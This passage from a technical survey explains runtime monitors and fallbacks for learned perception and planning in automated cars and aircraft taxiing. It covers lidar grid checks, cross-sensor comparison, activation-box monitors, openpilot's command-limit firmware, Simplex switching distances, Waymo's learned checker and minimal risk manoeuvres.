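To measure accuracy, Buerkle and colleagues inserted errors into a perfect object list from CARLA. The grid reliably detected errors that placed an object at least 0.7 m too far away with 0.5 m cells, and at least 0.4 m too far away with 0.2 m cells. Errors that make an object seem closer are harder to detect, but they mostly make the car more cautious. The motion check, which complements the grid, cannot find a constant position error, but in the pedestrian scene it found more than 95 percent of occasional errors larger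 than 0.4 m.

The grid still missed about 10 percent of errors in a busy intersection, however large the errors were, because other objects hid some road users from the lidar. With real lidar recordings, it also detected at most about 90 percent of errors. On a small processor suitable for safety-certified hardware, the grid took about 18 ms to run and the motion check took about 13 ms.

These tests show how large an error must be before the monitor can detect it. They don't show how many of a real network's errors it would catch, because a program created the errors by moving objects or changing their speeds, and never removed an object. *Safe Perception* (2022) covers a case closer to the missed pedestrian. It uses a rule-based lidar filter to check a learned lidar detector, PointPillars. The detector missed some prominent objects near the car. The filter found most of them, and those it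 missed were heavily occluded and not directly relevant to the car. But the filter and the detector use the same lidar, so if it returns no points from a person, both miss that person. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the model and the check on it.

Another approach is to run two detectors and compare the objects they list. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, using a one-eighth-scale model car with an ordinary stereo camera and a lidar camera. Their monitor compares the class, distance, width and height of objects, but only within a region ahead of the car that depends on its speed and steering. In their pseudocode, an unmatched object counts as a disagreement only once it is older than a timeout, so on the example car that timeout would use up part of the 0.30 s.

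The monitor gave the expected result in all three test scenes, including one in which only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy. But nothing moved in any of the scenes, and the two channels were not very independent, because both used a YOLO Nano detector and took their distances from the lidar camera.

### Working out which sensor is wrong

When two lists disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't reveal which. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combined many comparisons to find out. They monitored Apollo in a simulator, where the camera, the lidar, the radar and the fusion program each produced an object list. Four lists make six pairs, and each pair gets three tests:

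- Both lists contain the same number of objects in the area that both cover.
- Matching objects are less than 2.5 m apart.
- Matching objects have the same class.

If only the camera misses the pedestrian, its count differs from those of the other three lists, which agree. A single camera error explains all six results. It is much less likely that the lidar, the radar and the fusion program all report the same pedestrian who isn't there.

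Real tests are sometimes wrong, so Antonante and colleagues use probabilities to weigh the possible explanations for a test result. Suppose a test has a 90 percent chance of detecting each wrong list and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm for each correct one. If only the camera's list is wrong, the test comparing it with the lidar's list passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10 percent. If both lists are wrong, the simplest model gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But if the camera and the lidar miss the same pedestrian, their counts agree and the test passes every time.

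The researchers also calculated how many simultaneous errors their 18 tests are guaranteed to identify. The number is five if a test always fails when either list is wrong, and three if it can pass when both are wrong. If a test can pass whenever anything is wrong, there is no guarantee. The researchers say this last kind of test is the easiest to build in practice.

They ran Apollo through scenes such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck and a lorry lying across the lane. Their main method correctly classified 93 percent of the possible faults as present or absent, but that figure is high partly because most possible faults are absent at any moment. The method found only 67 percent of the faults that were present, and 85 percent of the faults it reported were real. Detecting whether anything was wrong was easier. Most methods found over 80 percent of faulty moments, and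 a simple rule that raises an alarm when any test fails did better than the main method. Adding comparisons between consecutive moments raised the best precision for faults in the object lists from about 90 to 97 percent.

The three experiments used different definitions of an error, so their percentages do not form a ranking:

| | Yang and Wang | Buerkle and colleagues | Antonante and colleagues |
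|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The detector's output over time | Lidar grid and motion history | Comparisons between four object lists |
| Errors | Rule violations by a real detector | Errors inserted into a perfect list | Errors made by Apollo's own perception |
| Caught | 29 of 31 | Over 90% of position errors above 0.7 m | 67% of individual faults |
| False alarms | None in 100 ordinary runs | Under 10% of alarms | 15% of reported faults |

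The 67 percent figure is the lowest but probably the most informative about real models, because the errors came from a complete perception system and the researchers judged them against the simulator's true object positions.

In a separate scene, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed 1.4 s to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres the camera and the lidar both missed it. With no sensor detecting the deer, no test failed, and the alarm stopped until the deer came back into the radar's view. The first alarm came early enough to prevent the collision, but only if the car did not treat the end of the alarm as evidence that the road was clear.

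### Confidence scores and normal activations

Failure predictors use signs of trouble in the network itself. The simplest is a confidence threshold, which rejects any output with a score below a set limit. It takes little computation, but it accepts confident errors, such as a pedestrian labelled as a statue with a score of 0.93 when the limit is 0.8. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) trained a network on three classes of clothing and then tested it on a fourth. The network still tended to give nearly all the probability to one or two of the classes it was trained on, so only a high threshold could reject the new items, and they used 0.9 and 0.99.

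Their box method examines activations, the values that the network's neurons take while it processes an image:

1. After training, the developer runs the network on labelled examples and keeps those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, a program records the activations in a layer near the output and groups similar records into clusters.
3. For each cluster, it stores every neuron's lowest and highest value. Together these ranges form a box.
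4. On the road, the monitor accepts an output only if all the activations lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) develops the method into a graded score. It defines a box as the product of the intervals [min φᵢ(x), max φᵢ(x)], where φᵢ(x) is the value of neuron i for training example x.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) has a small example with two neurons. All the training examples in it received the same label from the network, some of them wrongly:

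| Training examples | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, first cluster | 0.078 to 0.222 | 0.062 to 0.162 |
| Correct, second cluster | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| Wrong | 0.289 to 0.389 | 0.281 to 0.381 |

A single box around all the correct examples would span 0.078 to 0.79 on one axis and 0.062 to 0.71 on the other, and would also contain every wrong example. Two separate boxes around the correct examples exclude the wrong ones. The method in this paper also keeps the third box, around the wrong examples, so the monitor can distinguish activations that resemble a known mistake from those that are only unfamiliar.

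Even a small box contains empty space. The first cluster has only two examples, at opposite corners of its box, (0.078, 0.062) and (0.222, 0.162). The monitor would accept (0.08, 0.16), although no correct example is close to it. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box does not prove that the output is correct. A point just outside a box may also be harmless. In a test on handwritten digits, they could remove all false alarms by enlarging the boxes by 9 percent. Their check took less than a millisecond per image.

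The box method might catch the pedestrian labelled as a statue, if the person's activations differ from those of real statues, but it cannot catch a pedestrian the detector missed. When Dario and colleagues applied the method to the YOLOv5 detector, they recorded one set of activations for each object it found, so a missed object had none to check.

To find missed objects, a predictor has to assess the whole frame. Developers train it on frames they have labeled good or bad. *LFA* (2026) describes such a predictor for camera detectors and labels a frame bad if the detector missed any object. Earlier methods used an average score over all classes, which can stay high even when the detector misses an object. If a detector scores 1.0 on cars but 0.67 on pedestrians because it missed one of three people, the average is still 0.83.

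Yatbaz and colleagues apply this to lidar. Their monitor reads statistical summaries of the detector's activations over several frames and predicts whether the detector is missing an object now or will soon miss one. It was better at separating good frames from bad ones than an otherwise identical monitor that used only one frame. The gain seems plausible because a person often becomes harder to detect gradually, for example while walking behind a parked car.

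Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor compares the detector's activations with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and rejects an image if the two networks represent it very differently. The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in everyday photographs, and 84.5 percent of those in the images that the monitor accepted. This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted images. The monitor also rejected 5 percent of good images, which at 20 frames a second would mean about one false alarm every second. A car could not brake for each of these, so an engineer has to weigh how many errors the monitor catches against how many correct outputs it rejects, both as shares of all cases.

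### The pedestrian whom no channel reported

The checks on the object list all start from something a sensor or network has reported. Suppose the person steps out from behind the van, and both the camera and lidar detectors miss them from the first frame. The plausibility rules have no entry to check. The tracker has no track, so the program never creates a ring buffer. The condition "ped" is false, so the temporal rule counts as satisfied, as it does for the statue. The two object lists match because both are empty.

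Aslam and colleagues' monitor returns "valid" when both lists are empty. Rejecting empty lists would not help, because both lists should also be empty on a clear road, and the car would stop whenever the road was clear.

Engineers can make this case rarer by giving the monitor evidence that the same networks have not processed. A lidar grid needs only enough points from the person's body to detect them, and an independent emergency brake can use the same kind of data. Memory helps if any channel has already reported the object. Antonante and colleagues suggest, for example, that their monitor could have assumed the deer was still there after it left the radar's view. A whole-frame predictor can raise an alarm even if no channel has reported the object, but that alarm alone does not give the planner the missing person's location.

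The evidence can also come from outside the car. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose combining the object lists of nearby vehicles and roadside sensors into a common picture, and comparing each car's list with it. A roadside camera could detect the person behind the van before the example car's sensors have any view of them. Pedestrians could also send their location from a handheld device, which could add people whom no sensor has in view. The common picture would still lack anyone without such a device whom no other vehicle or roadside sensor has detected. The proposal is so far a concept without test results, and the paper lists the real-time limits of monitoring from outside the vehicle among the unsolved problems.

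## Checking trajectories and commands before they reach the actuators

The example car has two more chances to stop an error that gets past the object list. It can check the planner's trajectory before the controller follows it, and the controller's commands before the brakes and steering carry them out. Commands are easier to check, because each is a few numbers and engineers know how hard a car can safely brake or steer.

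### Limits on a single command

The simplest check compares each command with a fixed range. If a value falls outside the range, the check can clamp it to the nearest limit, as Autoware.Auto's vehicle interface does, or block the whole message. If a braking command is out of range, the car still brakes when the value is clamped, but the brakes receive no new command when the message is blocked. Blocking therefore works best as a second layer, behind software that already clamps its own commands. A message that is still out of range when it reaches the second layer is a sign that the software is faulty.

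A rate limit restricts how quickly a value can change. An old comma.ai document, *openpilot Safety*, describes one for Toyota cars. Steering torque could range from −1,500 to 1,500 in the car's own units, and could not rise from zero to the maximum in less than 1.5 s. At 100 commands a second, that allows an increase of at most 10 units per command. If the network's output jumped from zero to full torque, the torque applied would reach only a fifth of the maximum after 0.3 s.

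A state-dependent limit changes with the car's motion. A car following a curve accelerates sideways at v²κ, where v is its speed and κ is the curvature, or 1 divided by the curve's radius. On a curve with a 50 m radius, κ is 0.02 per metre. At 10 m/s, the sideways acceleration is 2 m/s², which is comfortable. At 30 m/s it would be 18 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide. A fixed curvature limit that allows normal street corners is therefore almost useless on a motorway. To keep sideways acceleration below 3 m/s², the limit has to fall from 0.03 per metre at 10 m/s to 0.0033 per metre at 30 m/s.

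A limit can also depend on what the actuator is doing. On the Toyotas, the commanded torque could be at most 350 units above the torque the steering motor was producing. Without this rule, the command could climb to 1,500 while the motor was stuck, and the wheel would jerk when the motor came free.

### openpilot's separate safety firmware

openpilot runs its neural network on one computer and its final command checks on another, a small board called the panda, which connects the driving computer to the car's internal network. comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that the panda stores a variable named "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control clears it. Pressing the brake pedal must always clear it immediately. While it is clear, the panda blocks control messages, whatever the driving computer sends. The exact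 trigger differs between makes. On some Hyundai cars, according to comma.ai's *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, control becomes allowed when the driver releases the SET or RESUME button.

Once control is allowed, every command must still pass the limits for that make of car. On Ford cars, for example, the firmware has applied these rules:

- Requested acceleration must lie between −3.5 and 2 m/s².
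- Curvature may change less per message at high speed than at low speed.
- Above 10 m/s, the commanded curvature must stay within 0.002 per metre of the measured curvature, or move back towards it.
- No message may disable the car's own automatic emergency braking.

The firmware also checks the data it receives from the car, because a speed-dependent limit will be wrong if the speed measurement is wrong. On the Fords, it withdraws permission if two speed readings differ by more than 2 m/s, if the main speed message has a wrong checksum, or if the car has marked its reading as unreliable.

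If the driving computer freezes, the panda can detect that the computer's heartbeat signal has stopped, but it has no commands to pass on and does not steer or brake on its own. The car stops following the bend and the driver has to steer, much as the openpilot user described in 2021. comma.ai accepts this outcome because openpilot is a level 2 system, which requires the driver to supervise at all times. In such a system, according to the blog post, "doing nothing is always a safe option". This argument does not apply to a driverless car, where nobody is ready to take the wheel.

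The blog post also states that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. This is true in the narrow sense that the firmware limits how abruptly a faulty network can move the car. The firmware can't make the car brake for a pedestrian the network has missed, and comma.ai leaves that to the driver.

The limits therefore have to give the driver enough time to react. comma.ai's current *Safety* documentation takes them from ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. By its calculation, the strongest steering they allow would move the car 1 m sideways in 0.9 s. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so it could start to leave the lane in slightly less time. A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel the movement and resist it in time, but one who is looking elsewhere probably will not.

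### Why a command within the limits can be wrong

Suppose the detector has missed the pedestrian and the controller requests an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². The command check has no information about the road, so it accepts the request, which is far below the limit of 2 m/s², changes smoothly and matches the car's measured motion.

A limit can also prevent the right response. The example car needs to brake at 6 m/s² for the pedestrian who appears 30 m ahead. With openpilot's limit of 3.5 m/s² and the usual 0.45 s of delays, it would cover 6.75 m before it began to brake and would reach the pedestrian at about 8 m/s (28 km/h). Raising the limit would solve this problem but would also let a faulty network brake much harder without cause, with traffic close behind. The car's own emergency brake can be exempt from the limit, which is a good reason for the Ford rule that protects it.

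In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar error in simulation. When openpilot came within about 2 m of the vehicle ahead, its camera no longer detected that vehicle, so the car accelerated and hit it. A check that only keeps commands within a set range would not block moderate acceleration.

### 360 simulated drives with faulty perception

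Chen and colleagues then measured how many such accidents different protections prevent. They connected openpilot to a driving simulator and falsified its network's outputs. In some runs they added 10 to 38 m to the distance to the vehicle ahead, with the largest error at the shortest range. In others they altered the predicted road curvature by 3 percent, and in the rest they did both.

The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph (22 m/s) on a dry motorway. The researchers combined six traffic situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or the vehicle ahead braking to a stop, with two starting distances and three types of error. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 360 simulations, or 120 for each type of error. Without protection, every run ended in a collision or a departure from the lane.

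They then added protections in different combinations:

- a simulated driver who brakes or steers 2.5 s after a warning or a visible danger;
- a command check that copies the panda's logic and limits acceleration to between −3.5 and 2 m/s²;
- automatic emergency braking, which uses either openpilot's falsified data or data from an independent source;
- a small neural network that takes over when its own commands differ too much from openpilot's.

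The table gives the percentage of accidents that each combination prevented:

| Protection | Distance errors | Curvature errors | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.00 | 48.33 | 69.17 |
| Driver and command check | 45.00 | 45.83 | 38.33 |
| Emergency braking, shared data | 19.17 | 40.00 | 25.83 |
| Emergency braking, own data | 100 | 40.83 | 41.67 |
| Driver, check and braking with shared data | 50.83 | 47.27 | 50.00 |
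| Driver, check and braking with own data | 100 | 53.33 | 51.67 |
| Learned controller | 32.50 | 40.00 | 23.08 |

The source of the emergency brake's data makes the largest difference. The brake divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and applies full force when that time falls below the car's speed divided by 9.8. Suppose the car is travelling at 16 m/s, 3 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead, and the true gap is 4.5 m. The time to collision is 1.5 s, which is under the limit of 1.6 s, so the car brakes fully. If an error adds 38 m to the measured gap, the brake calculates 14.2 s instead. Even at the moment of impact it would calculate 12.7 s, well above the 4.2 s at which it starts even partial braking. This is a common-cause failure, because the same false distance makes both the cruise control and the brake that should correct it fail.

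Emergency braking helped less with curvature errors because it does not steer. It prevented about 40 percent of the accidents from these errors, only because the car sometimes sped towards the vehicle ahead, triggered the brake and stopped before it left the lane.

The command check's own effect is hard to determine because Chen and colleagues never tested it alone. With distance errors, adding the check to the driver raised the share of accidents prevented from 40 to 45 percent, or from 48 to 54 of 120 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. With curvature errors, the share fell slightly. With both errors at once, it fell from 69.17 to 38.33 percent, or by 37 runs, which is too many to be chance. Chen and colleagues do not explain this drop. They attribute the lower rates in combinations with emergency braking to the brake overriding the driver's steering, but emergency braking was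 off in these runs. The check also had the lowest priority, so it should not have overridden the driver.

The driver's results also depend on the assumed reaction time. With curvature errors, the driver alone prevented 77.5 percent of accidents when reacting after 1 s and 40 percent when reacting after 3.5 s. The combination of driver, command check and emergency braking with shared data prevented 47.27 percent of curvature accidents on a dry road, but only 18.33 percent with a quarter of the normal friction, roughly that of an icy road.

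These percentages are not real-world crash rates, since the researchers inserted an error into each of those runs and the simulated driver follows fixed rules. openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an inserted error, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. But the comparison between shared and independent data is convincing, because the emergency brake used the same formula both times and only its input changed.

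### Checking a planned path

A trajectory is more useful to a monitor than a single command because it gives the car's intended position over the next few seconds. The monitor can check whether the trajectory starts at the car's actual position and whether the car can physically follow it. It can also place an outline of the car at each point and check that the outline stays inside the road edges on the map. To check for collisions, it compares the outline with the predicted position of every object at the same moment.

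A validator that checks the car's outline only at the trajectory points can miss a collision between them. At 15 m/s, points 0.5 s apart are 7.5 m apart on the road. If the car is 4.5 m long, there is a 3 m gap between one outline and the next, and a pedestrian standing in that gap overlaps neither. The validator therefore has to test the whole area the car sweeps through between points.

The check also has to cover the whole time span, because two cars can collide before they stop even if the gap between them exceeds the difference in their stopping distances. Suppose two cars are travelling 6 m apart at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 5 m/s², and the rear car starts to brake a second later, at 8 m/s². The front car needs 40 m to stop and the rear car 45 m, including its delay, so the gap is 1 m more than the difference. But the rear car is faster than the front car for the first 2.7 s after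 the front car brakes. It would have gained 6.7 m by then, so the two collide before either has stopped.

The hardest choice is what to assume about other people. A pedestrian on the pavement 2 m from the lane could reach it in about 0.7 s by running at 3 m/s. If the validator rejected every trajectory that would be dangerous in that case, the car could not drive past a busy pavement at 15 m/s. A validator that assumes pedestrians will keep walking as they are accepts these trajectories, but will sometimes be wrong. Engineers have to decide which movements are likely enough to guard against, and a few fixed rules capture that judgement poorly.

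### The last point at which braking still works

Engineers can make sure that a simple, verified backup controller is always able to take over, instead of judging the learned controller's whole plan. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, the learned controller drives the car while a monitor watches the car's state. The monitor switches to the backup if the car is about to reach a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Aviation engineers usually call this approach run-time assurance, and ASTM standard F3269 describes it for unmanned aircraft.

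The monitor does not need to know whether the learned controller is right. It only needs to know whether the backup could still save the situation if the monitor waited until its next check. For a backup that brakes in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle, an engineer can derive the switching distance from these quantities:

- v is the car's speed;
- a is the greatest acceleration that the learned controller can command;
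- b is the deceleration that the backup can rely on;
- τ is the time between two checks plus the time the brakes need to take hold;
- m is a margin for measurement error.

In the worst case, the car passes one check just before the limit and keeps accelerating until the brakes take hold. In that time it covers vτ + aτ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aτ. It then needs (v + aτ)²/(2b) to stop. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

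d ≤ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) + m.

For the example car, suppose the monitor runs every 0.05 s and the brakes need 0.25 s, so τ is 0.30 s. With a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and a margin of 1 m, the switching distances are:

| Speed | Dry road, braking at 6 m/s² | Slippery road, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13.5 m | 18.1 m |
| 15 m/s | 25.9 m | 36.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 42.5 m | 60.1 m |

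If a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s on a dry road, the learned controller can keep driving for about 4 m, or just over a quarter of a second, before the backup must brake. On the slippery road, the car is already closer to the pedestrian than the switching distance when the pedestrian appears.

The formula also depends on the command limits, because the monitor can calculate a worst case for the interval between checks only if acceleration is limited. That worst case holds however badly the learned controller behaves.

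The guarantee depends on d and b. If the road is more slippery than the engineers assumed, the backup starts too late. If d comes from the detector that missed the pedestrian, the calculation includes no obstacle and the monitor never switches to the backup. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, questions whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can clearly do so for the braking formula, but not for recognising pedestrians.

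### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

An aircraft on a runway is an easier case, because the monitor can find the aircraft's position without a camera. Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, described a demonstration in which a network estimates the position of the runway's centre line from camera images and other software uses the estimate to steer. The safety system had to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it there unnecessarily. The project's conference paper is *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020).

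Conventional monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line in three ways:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with edge and pattern detection | If satellite data are missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time | If the other two are unavailable |

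A selector chooses the monitor with the highest estimated confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it stopped, and commands normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. The team generated both programs automatically from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs meet those specifications. A separate out-of-distribution check on the camera image lets the network resume after a temporary slowdown or halt.

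Slowing down can make a halt unnecessary. Suppose the aircraft is 2 m from the centre line, points 5 degrees away from it and can brake at 1.5 m/s². At 8 m/s it would need 21 m to stop and would drift another 1.9 m sideways, ending up 3.9 m from the line. At 4 m/s it would drift only 0.5 m and end up 2.5 m from the line. If the limit were 3.5 m, the aircraft would have to halt at 8 m/s but could continue at 4 m/s, which would give the network time to recover.

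The team deliberately trained the network badly to create a dangerous fault. They trained one version only on morning images and tested its steering at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the learned component. The demonstration shows that the monitoring works on faults the team chose, but it gives no detection rate, so how many other faults the monitors would miss is unknown.

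The monitors are also not fully independent. The computer-vision monitor uses a different algorithm from the network, but glare on the camera could affect both. Small velocity errors add up over time in the satellite monitor's position, so the system corrects it with the vision estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the correction could introduce the error into the satellite monitor. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two, so it could start with the same error.

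Choosing the limit takes testing, because a tight limit would make the monitor interrupt constantly and a loose one might let the aircraft leave the runway. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes tests of a similar taxiing system in a flight simulator. The researchers varied the aircraft's starting position and heading. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet (9 m) of the centre line, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. Runs that started left of the line stayed within the limit much more often than runs that started on the right, which suggests a weakness in the training data, the camera's placement or the controller.

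Other rules tolerate brief errors. One raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees lasts for about 10 s. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s could drift nearly 9 m sideways in that time, so such a rule also needs a position limit. When a rule is violated, a switch can replace the network's estimate with one from simple dead reckoning, or the aircraft can stop and contact a remote operator.

### Waymo's learned checker

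No conventional instrument measures whether a trajectory is safe among pedestrians and other traffic, so a robotaxi has no equivalent of the satellite monitor. Waymo, whose cars drive without a human at the wheel, uses AI to check trajectories as well as to propose them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) described an independent validation layer on board each car, a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

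The best argument for a learned checker is that good driving often depends on context. A fixed rule against crossing a solid line would leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry, while a learned checker could recognise that the other lane is clear. It could also estimate which pedestrians are likely to step into the road, the judgement that a simple trajectory validator cannot make. Checking a proposed trajectory may also be easier than producing a good one, so a checker could be more reliable than the planner without being more capable overall.

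The first argument against using a learned checker to compensate for an unverifiable planner is that the team then has two components it can't fully verify. Formal tools can prove some properties of a network, but they can also show that others don't hold. Cofer (2023) reports an analysis of a network that steers an aircraft away from others. The analysis found that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction, but in some cases failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

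A learned backup can also replace one kind of accident with another. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the basic two-layer network that took over from openpilot prevented nearly all forward collisions caused by distance errors, but the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in about two thirds of runs. This happened even though the researchers gave the network correct sensor data. The result is weak evidence about Waymo's system, which is much larger.

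The more serious problem is that the planner and the checker may fail together. Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe trajectory once in 10,000 cases, and the checker misses 1 percent of them. If the two fail independently, one unsafe trajectory in a million gets through. Now suppose that a fraction β of the planner's errors have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as an object that neither has learned to recognise. The share of unsafe trajectories that get through is then β + (1 − β) × 0.01:

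| Errors with a shared cause | Unsafe trajectories that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 92,000 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 20,000 |

When 10 percent of errors are shared, halving the checker's own miss rate improves the result only from 1 in 92,000 to 1 in 96,000. Removing the causes of the shared errors would help far more.

Waymo's descriptions do not make clear how much its validation layer shares with the model that generates trajectories. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, also calls the layer separate, but it says that the World Decoder, part of the company's main AI model, generates both the car's trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the trajectory and the check on it. The layer might still catch the error through other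 data or its physical constraints, and Waymo's combination of cameras, lidar and radar makes it less likely that one sensor fault will leave both the model and the layer without usable sensor data.

Separating the planner from the checker gives Waymo a trajectory to test before the car follows it. But Waymo gives no detection rates for the checker, so outsiders can't tell how many unsafe trajectories it stops, and no figures for how often it rejects safe ones. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, cannot meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a head start over newer rivals.

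## Choosing the response when a check fails

Every alarm needs a response that the car can carry out with the parts that still work. The example car has six main options, listed from mildest to most severe. The last is a minimal risk manoeuvre, a planned way of bringing the vehicle to a safer state, such as stopping at the roadside.

| Response | What must still work | How long it stays safe | Where it creates danger |
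|---|---|---|---|
| Discard one result | The next frame | One or two frames | Repeated rejections leave only old data |
| Hold or extrapolate the last result | The tracker and the car's own motion sensors | A few tenths of a second | Someone steps out after the last valid frame |
| Slow down | Brakes, and enough perception for the lower speed | While the remaining perception is reliable | Fast traffic behind |
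| Switch to a fallback | The fallback and its own data | Often only seconds | A fault that affects both controllers |
| Hand over to a person | An attentive person and working controls | While the person can drive | The time before the person takes control |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Brakes, and for a roadside stop also steering and a view to the side and rear | Until the surroundings change | A stop in a live lane |

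### Old data, a lower speed and a second controller

Discarding one object list delays the example car's next update by 50 ms, during which the car travels 0.75 m. The planner must treat the list as missing, not as empty.

If the planner keeps using the last list instead, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s is 28 cm from the listed position after 0.2 s and 1.4 m away after a second. Extrapolation removes this error while the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed. If they start to run, accelerating at 3 m/s², the extrapolated position is 6 cm off after 0.2 s and 1.5 m off after a second. Neither method can add a person who was not in the last valid frame, so the 0.30 s allowance for noticing a fault still applies even if the tracker extrapolates well.

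Held commands also go out of date. Suppose commands stop arriving while the car is following a bend with a 100 m radius at 15 m/s. If the road then straightens and the steering is still held, the car crosses the 0.85 m of spare lane width within 13 m of the end of the bend, or in just under 0.9 s. Robots that compute their next actions while carrying out earlier ones have a similar problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that designers must decide when actions based on new observations should replace the earlier sequence.

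Slowing down mainly helps with later hazards. Braking gently from 15 to 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 2.5 s and 31 m, so it does not save a pedestrian who is already 30 m ahead. But once the car has slowed to 10 m/s, it has 1.72 s to detect a fault when someone appears 30 m ahead.

A fallback controller can brake harder, but it often has less information. If it stops the car by dead reckoning with an initial heading error of one degree, the car drifts 0.5 m sideways while braking from 15 m/s at 4 m/s². From 30 m/s, it drifts 2 m and leaves its lane.

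### Handing over to a person

The standard levels of driving automation differ in who provides the fallback. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system issues a takeover request (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*). At Level 4, the system performs the fallback itself.

A person is usually too slow to take over when the pedestrian steps out from behind the van. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, cite estimates that test drivers in California took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 s to take manual control after an alert, even though they were trained and their job was to watch the car. The example car must be braking fully within 0.75 s, so even an instant alert would come too late.

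Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes in California from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. In 41 of them the automation disengaged first, and in 68 percent of those the collision was the next event. Because the sample contains only crashes, it can't show how often handovers end in one, but an earlier study they cite found about one crash per 178 disengagements. Most of the 41 disengagements happened because an operator was being cautious or another road user was reckless, and none happened because of a fault in the car's own system. The figures therefore show how little time people had, but provide little evidence about handovers that a monitor triggers.

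A remote operator needs a working radio link and time to understand the scene. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that the operator gets information mainly from the car's own sensors. If the monitor has just rejected the camera's images, the operator may be looking at the same faulty images. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) ties remote driving to what the vehicle can do alone, which makes sense because the radio link can fail while the car is moving.

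### Where a minimal risk manoeuvre ends

The manoeuvre aims to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a standstill. Kröger and Brettin stress that this is only the least risky state available at that moment, and its risk may still be unacceptable. A stop that was safe at first can become dangerous as traffic changes.

The harder the car brakes, the more room the traffic behind needs. Suppose another car follows at 15 m/s, and its driver reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The follower needs a gap of 22.5 m to avoid a collision if the example car also brakes at 6 m/s², but only 3.4 m if the example car brakes at 2 m/s². A gentle stop is therefore much safer for the traffic behind, provided nobody is in front.

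Once the car has stopped, it is an obstacle. A driver with the same reaction time and brakes needs 37 m to stop from 14 m/s (50 km/h) and 120 m from 30 m/s. If the car has stopped 60 m beyond the crest of a hill, drivers coming over the crest can stop in time on a city street but may hit it on a motorway.

*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) considers a faulty vehicle in a line of automated ones. The vehicle can brake immediately in its lane, or move out of the lane and then brake. Moving out first protects the traffic behind, but more parts have to keep working for longer. The shoulder may also be blocked. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) includes a "safe halt" that fails to stop the vehicle before it reaches an obstacle on the hard shoulder, and estimates that such obstacles occur about once a week.

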